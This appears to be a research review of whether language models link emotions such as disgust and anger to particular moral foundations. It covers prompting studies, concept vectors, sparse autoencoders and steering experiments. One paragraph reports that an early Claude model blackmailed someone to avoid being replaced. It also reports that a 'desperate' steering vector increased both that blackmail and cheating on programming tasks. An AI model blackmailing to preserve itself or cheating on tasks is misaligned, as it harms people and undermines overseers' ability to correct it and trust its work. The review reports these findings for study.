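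The negative stories did not shift blame in a consistent direction on 250 longer posts from r/AmItheAsshole. Qwen3 4B blamed the writer less often after them, while GPT-4.1 seemed to blame the writer slightly more often. Perhaps a long post contains so much emotional material of its own that the added story matters less.

Shaw and colleagues also used a classifier to measure how strongly each explanation of these verdicts drew on the five moral foundations. The scores typically changed by less than 2 per cent, whatever the story. So an emotional story could change a verdict without changing the kind of moral concern the model gave as its reason. This is some evidence against the idea that bad feelings increase reliance on particular foundations. But the analysis does not isolate the effect of disgust, because it averaged over ten negative stories that evoked different emotions.

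These experiments are recent, but most of the models they tested are older or smaller than those in Saim and Jiang's study. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Shaw and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 often shifted less than the small models, but its shift on the 500 everyday situations was still large. It would be risky to assume from GPT-5.1's fairly stable ratings alone that current models don't have the problem.

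### Crossing emotions with foundations

To test for a specific link, researchers would have to combine several emotions with several kinds of violation and look for an interaction, meaning that the effect of an emotion depends on the foundation. These invented results show changes in acceptability from a neutral version:

| | Model A, cheating | Model A, degradation | Model B, cheating | Model B, degradation |
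|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −1.0 | −0.4 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Disgust | −0.6 | −1.2 | −1.2 | −0.8 |

In both models, disgust lowers the ratings of degradation more than anger does, but only in model A is this effect specific to degradation. Model A's ratings with disgust are 0.8 lower than with anger for degradation and 0.4 higher for cheating. The difference between these two effects, −1.2, is the interaction. In model B, the ratings are 0.4 lower with disgust than with anger for both violations, so the interaction is zero. Someone who tested only degradation might wrongly conclude that both models had learned the link between disgust and purity.

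The nearest existing experiment, in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), steered models towards disgust or sadness and had them judge cases of harm, unfairness and impurity. Disgust reliably increased condemnation overall. Model B would show the same increase, so this result doesn't show whether there is a specific link. The cases were also unevenly matched to the emotions, since all the scenarios from research on sadness counted as fairness. A balanced design would use every situation with every emotion.

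Moral Foundations Theory is about people who witness or hear of a violation, so the experimenters could give the emotion to an onlooker in each situation, as in "My sister was disgusted when she found out." They could replace "disgusted" with "furious", or with "surprised" for the neutral version. The sister's disapproval might make the act look worse, but it would do so for cheating and degradation alike, so it would not create an interaction between the emotion and the type of violation.

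Naming the emotion brings back the problem of shared words such as "disgusting". *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) avoids this by having a model write a scene of about 100 words that would evoke an emotion without naming it. A second model then rates how pleasant and how intense the feeling in the scene is. Experimenters studying moral foundations would also need people to confirm that the scenes convey disgust and not anger.

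The situations should be ones that the model rates near the middle of the scale before an emotion is added. If it already rates an act of degradation at 1, adding disgust can't lower the rating further, and a real link would not show up. Many more than four people would also have to rate the same versions to show whether the model's pattern resembles theirs.

Social-Chem-101 already has foundation labels for the rules of conduct that go with its situations, so Saim and Jiang's data could be a starting point if someone reassigned the emotions at random. The difficulty is that the data may have too few situations involving purity. GPT-5.1's shifts had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so a rough calculation suggests that an experiment would need about 500 situations per foundation to have a good chance of detecting an interaction of 0.2. If purity is as rare among the 4,678 situations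 as in the Reddit corpus, where it appeared in 2 per cent of comments, only about 94 would qualify. Researchers would have to write most of the others themselves and decide which acts are really impure and which are merely strange, a distinction that has long been disputed.

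## Moral foundations and emotions inside the model

Prompting experiments compare a model's inputs with its outputs. Researchers with access to the model's internal calculations can also check whether it processes disgust and degradation in related ways, even if its answers don't show it.

### Concept vectors and sparse autoencoders

A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in a series of steps called layers. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and uses 4,096 numbers per token, so each list is a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A concept vector is a direction in that space that separates texts with a concept from texts without it.

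To build a concept vector, researchers average the activations for texts that contain the concept, subtract the average for contrast texts, and scale the result to a length of 1. If each text had two activations instead of 4,096, texts about degradation might average (5, 3) and contrast texts (2, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which has a length of 5, so the vector is (0.6, 0.8). Researchers then project a new text onto the vector by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A text with activations (4, 2) scores 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.0, and one with (1, 0) scores 0.6. The higher score means the first text is more like the texts about degradation.

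Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. In 4,096 dimensions, two random directions almost always have a cosine within 0.05 of zero, so even a value of 0.2 is much larger than chance would typically produce.

The explanation may be mundane. A concept vector captures every consistent difference between the two sets of texts it is built from, so if the degradation texts all mention blood and the contrast texts never do, the vector will partly represent blood.

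A sparse autoencoder helps separate such mixtures. It is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activations by adding together a few "features" from a very large set. One autoencoder for the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B has about 131,000 features but uses only 64 for any token. This limit encourages each feature to specialize. To learn what a feature responds to, researchers read the passages that activate it most strongly.

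### Directions for the five foundations

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, built concept vectors for 14 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The models form seven pairs, each with a base and an instruction-tuned version, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The team also used sparse autoencoders on the four models for which trained autoencoders were publicly available.

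Yu and colleagues built the vectors from one-sentence scenes of wrongdoing, such as a girl laughing at a student who forgets her lines in a school play. They started with a published set, had GPT-5 mini expand it to about 200 scenes per foundation, and asked experts to check the additions. A sixth category, breaches of ordinary social convention, served as a contrast. Because the scenes describe wrongs, the vector they call "care" represents harm, and the one they call "sanctity" represents degradation.

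They then projected comments from the Reddit corpus onto the vectors, keeping only comments whose human label was clear. They measured separation as the gap between the scores of moral and non-moral comments, divided by the typical spread within each group. Across the seven base models and five foundations, separation ranged from 0.16 to 0.71, with the highest value for purity in Qwen2.5-7B.

These separations are modest. Yu and colleagues also measured the chance that a randomly chosen comment with the label outscores a randomly chosen non-moral one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. For the median base model, this was 61 per cent for authority, the easiest foundation to separate, and 56 per cent for loyalty, the hardest. They chose the best layer for each result using the same comments, which makes the figures somewhat better than they would be on new ones. But the test was demanding,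 because the vectors came from scenes of wrongdoing, while the Reddit labels also cover virtues.

Instruction tuning increased the separation by 0.35 for care in Llama-3.1-8B and by 0.25 for purity in Mistral-7B, but reduced it for all five foundations in Qwen2.5-7B, by 0.09 to 0.34. In the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, moral comments scored lower than non-moral ones in about a third of the combinations of layer and foundation. Instruction tuning reduced this share to 4 per cent.

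Because the base models already separate the foundations to some extent, Yu and colleagues conclude that the structure comes from pretraining and that later training only reshapes it. This seems right, but the finding does not show which part of the pretraining text produced the structure.

The loyalty and authority foundations nearly coincided in all 14 models, so it would be hard to test whether anger is closer to one than to the other. Purity was distinct from the other foundations in 12 models, which makes it a better candidate for a specific link with an emotion. But purity's separation may depend on the method. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) studied smaller models with different texts and found that purity most consistently grouped with care.

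### What the features respond to

Yu and colleagues also looked for the autoencoder features closest to each foundation vector. They searched 50,000 web documents for passages that activated these features and had GPT-5.1 describe what the passages had in common. Psychologists and computer science students then checked the descriptions and corrected about 8 per cent of them.

Some features fit their assigned foundations well, such as one for graphic descriptions of extreme suffering. Others are only loosely related, such as a feature for mentions of assistants assigned to authority and one for the quality of medical evidence assigned to fairness. The paper also describes one feature inconsistently, as "emotional distress" in the text and as organizational management in the table.

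The feature for extreme suffering shows how emotions and foundations can become mixed. Its sample passage describes maggots eating a rabbit alive, which falls under the care foundation but would also disgust most readers. If many accounts of harm are like this, a vector for disgust could align with one for harm even if the model had no special connection between the two ideas.

### Pushing a model along a moral direction

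A vector that separates texts may not influence what the model does. To test this, Yu and colleagues steered the models by adding a multiple of a foundation vector to the activations at one layer. They recorded how the models' answers changed on the six-foundation moral questionnaire by Atari and colleagues. They combined equality and proportionality into fairness and scored the answers from 1 to 5. The largest vector they added was a fifth of the typical size of the activations at that layer.

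In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for the matching foundation rose or fell roughly in proportion to the push. The changes were often small. The reported slopes imply that the strongest push raised scores by about 0.08 points in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and 0.28 in the instruction-tuned version, and by about 0.03 and 0.52 in the same versions of Mistral-7B. In the Qwen models, by contrast, the base versions were two to four times as easy to steer as the instruction-tuned ones.

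Steering along the ten autoencoder features closest to a foundation vector together had a larger effect than steering along the vector itself in 17 of 20 comparisons. When Yu and colleagues steered with the foundation vectors, accuracy on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.25 percentage points, so steering did not simply break the models.

The count of 68 is less impressive than it looks, because small pushes in almost any direction produce changes roughly proportional to their size, and Yu and colleagues searched every layer for the one where the score rose most. The count also covers only the matching score, so a vector that made a model agree more with every moral statement would also pass.

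Yu and colleagues dealt with that problem better in a further experiment. They steered along the difference between the care and authority vectors and gave the models a questionnaire about general values, scored so that a tendency to agree with everything would not affect the results. Care should be associated with values such as benevolence, and authority with values such as tradition. The scores moved in the predicted direction in 64 of 84 cases. Answers to a single question about political ideology moved as predicted in only 4 of 14 models.

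### Directions and neurons for emotions

Other researchers have looked for emotions inside models in much the same way. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2025) used 6,800 short accounts of events, whose writers had also reported what they felt. The researchers asked ten models from five families to name the emotion, and analysed only the accounts that a model labelled correctly.

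The researchers first trained simple classifiers to read the emotion from the activations. In every model, accuracy levelled off around the middle layers. They then copied activations from one account into the model's processing of another, a method called activation patching. When they copied the right parts of the middle layers, the model often assigned the first account's emotion to the second. This shows that the activations there affect the model's answer as well as containing information about the emotion.

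In the same study, Tak and colleagues also built vectors for "appraisals", the psychological term for a person's assessments of an event, such as how pleasant it was or who was responsible. These vectors aligned with the emotion vectors in ways that psychologists would expect. In Llama 3.2 1B, steering towards "someone else was responsible" made the model answer "anger" more often, and steering away from it made the model answer "guilt" more often. This approach is promising for research on moral foundations, because responsibility also helps to determine whether the writer of a post expresses anger or guilt.

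Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have "Emotion Neurons"?*, searched for individual neurons instead of directions. They gave models artificial dialogues labelled with six basic emotions and identified a set of neurons that responded consistently to each emotion. The effect on emotion recognition of switching these neurons off depended on which layers they were in and how many were switched off. Lee and colleagues conclude that models process emotion across many layers.

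Switching neurons off can be an unreliable test. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, report that the usual way of doing this sometimes has counterintuitive effects. A single neuron also often responds to several unrelated things, so one that responds to both disgust and degradation would not necessarily show that the model links them.

Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) is the most detailed work on a commercial model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues listed 171 words for emotions and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write short stories about characters experiencing each emotion. They recorded the model's activations as it processed the stories and used them to derive a vector for each emotion.

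The vectors respond to more than emotional words. When a user reported taking a dose of Tylenol and asked for advice, the "afraid" vector became more active as the dose rose to dangerous levels, with the rest of the message unchanged. The "angry" vector became active when a user asked for help increasing engagement among young, poorer people who spent heavily. But that request involves both harm and unfair exploitation, so the example does not link anger to a particular foundation.

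Steering with these vectors also changed behaviour. In one test, an early version of the model could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and it did so 22 per cent of the time without steering. The "desperate" vector raised that rate and the "calm" vector lowered it. On programming tasks, the "desperate" vector led to more cheating, sometimes with no emotional language in the model's reasoning. Emotion vectors can therefore influence a model whose text sounds calm, which is one reason not to rely entirely on studies of tone.

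Anthropic reports that the vectors come from pretraining and that later training changes how strongly they activate. Later training made "gloomy" and "reflective" more active, for example, and "exasperated" less active. Yu and colleagues found a similar pattern for the moral foundations.

Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, doubt that the findings show emotions. They point out that human emotions do not have such uniform patterns in the brain, and that Claude's vectors do not reorganize attention, motivation and the speed of decisions as emotions do in animals. Researchers can study the links between emotions and moral foundations without settling this question, because a model could represent disgust and degradation in related ways without feeling anything.

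### Comparing the two sets of directions

No published study appears to have compared emotion vectors with foundation vectors in the same model. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports the closest intervention. It steered moral judgments with a single vector for emotional context, so its results cannot separate the effect of disgust from that of anger.

Researchers already have most of what they need for the comparison. Yu and colleagues and Tak and colleagues both studied the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers could build vectors for disgust, anger and compassion from accounts of emotional events, and vectors for degradation, cheating and harm from moral scenes, then calculate the cosine similarity between each emotion vector and each moral vector. If the model linked disgust specifically to degradation, disgust would align more closely with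 degradation than with cheating, and this difference would be larger for disgust than for anger.

The result could depend on the layer. In Llama 3.2 1B, the alignment between emotions and appraisals was strongest in the early layers and had almost vanished by the last one. Researchers should therefore examine all the layers or use separate texts to choose one, because picking the layer with the strongest link would exaggerate that link.

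As a second step, researchers could add the disgust vector to the model's activations while it rates how wrong various acts of degradation and cheating are, then repeat the experiment with an anger vector of the same length. If disgust is linked specifically to degradation, the disgust vector should make ratings of degradation harsher, relative to those of cheating, than the anger vector does. Adding random vectors would show how much the ratings shift when the activations are changed in an arbitrary direction. Researchers could also remove the disgust direction from the activations and see whether judgments of degradation become milder while those of cheating stay the same.

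Unlike prompts such as Saim and Jiang's, this method doesn't require anyone in the scene to say they are disgusted, so the emotion is not explicit evidence about anyone's character. This advantage is only partial, because Anthropic found that the vectors also represent story characters' emotions. After the push, the model might process the scene as though someone in it were disgusted.

### A general good–bad direction

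Disgust, anger, cheating and degradation are all negative, and a model may represent this with a direction common to all of them. If so, their vectors will have positive cosine similarity even if the model has learned no specific links between particular emotions and moral foundations.

Reblitz-Richardson paired each moral sentence with a similar neutral one and used the pairs to find directions for six moral foundations in a version of OLMo 2 with about a billion parameters. The average cosine similarity between these directions was 0.26, compared with 0.013 for non-moral concepts such as tense and grammaticality. The foundations therefore have something in common, which could be moral content, emotional tone or both. Reblitz-Richardson suggests a control that could distinguish these explanations, using non-moral emotional texts paired with similar neutral ones, but did not run it.

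If the shared part is emotional tone, and the vectors for anger and disgust contain just as much of it, each of them would have a cosine of about 0.26 with every foundation. These invented results add one specific link to that background:

| | Cheating | Degradation |
|---|---|---|
| **Anger** | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| **Disgust** | 0.26 | 0.50 |

Removing the shared direction from all four vectors reduces three of the cosines to 0, including the one for anger and cheating. The cosine for disgust and degradation falls to (0.50 − 0.26) / (1 − 0.26), or about 0.32. The first row alone could therefore mislead a researcher into concluding that the model had learned to connect anger with cheating.

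To find the shared direction, researchers could contrast good and bad things that involve neither wrongdoing nor a particular emotion, such as reliable and unreliable batteries. Tak and colleagues did something similar when they removed the overlap between appraisals before steering. Constructionists object to such corrections, so it would be sensible to publish the results with and without the correction.

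Yu and colleagues scored their scenes with a word list to check whether a general negative tone could explain their vectors. The average score was +0.21 for scenes of betrayal, +0.01 for breaches of convention and −0.19 for scenes of subversion, where higher scores are more positive. They conclude that a single negative direction probably does not explain the vectors. But the betrayal scenes probably scored as positive because they contain words such as "friend" and "team", so the check measures the scenes' vocabulary rather than what happens in them.

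The problem also affects steering. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) describes a direction for moral content in 14 models. Adding it to a prompt asking what an act was "a matter of" made the models more likely to answer with moral words, as intended. But adding it to prompts asking for a judgment generally made the models' evaluations more negative, even of things unrelated to morality. A disgust vector could easily do the same, so the test has to include cheating.

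### Shared words and excessive pushes

The texts used to build the vectors can also create a link. A story that Claude writes about disgust may well contain rotten food or a corrupt official, and GPT-5 mini may put the same things in a scene about degradation. The two vectors would then align because the texts share subject matter, just as two word lists overlap when both contain "disgusting".

To avoid this, the disgust texts could describe revolting things that involve no wrongdoing, such as a cockroach running across a plate, and the degradation scenes could leave out filth, blood and words for disgust. Researchers could then add physical contamination to the scenes in a second version to see how much of the link depends on it. Sparse autoencoders would help to explain any remaining overlap by indicating whether it comes from a feature for blood or the word "disgusting", or from one for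 moral corruption.

The questionnaire used to measure the effect also needs careful wording. If the model must answer whether some conduct is upsetting or revolting, a disgust vector could change its answer by affecting the emotional word instead of the moral judgment. It would be safer to have the model rate plainly described acts.

Steering a model too strongly can make its output incoherent. In *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026), steering towards joy left the text fluent, but steering towards anger produced garbled profanity. A change in moral ratings at that strength would mean very little. But steering towards disgust can work. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), the target emotion strongly affected how much disgust human readers saw in the text.

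Even a clear link would not show where the model learned it. Researchers could investigate this by running the same test on the *DataDecide* models trained with and without Reddit. The largest of these are about the same size as the smallest model in which Reblitz-Richardson found distinct directions for the foundations.
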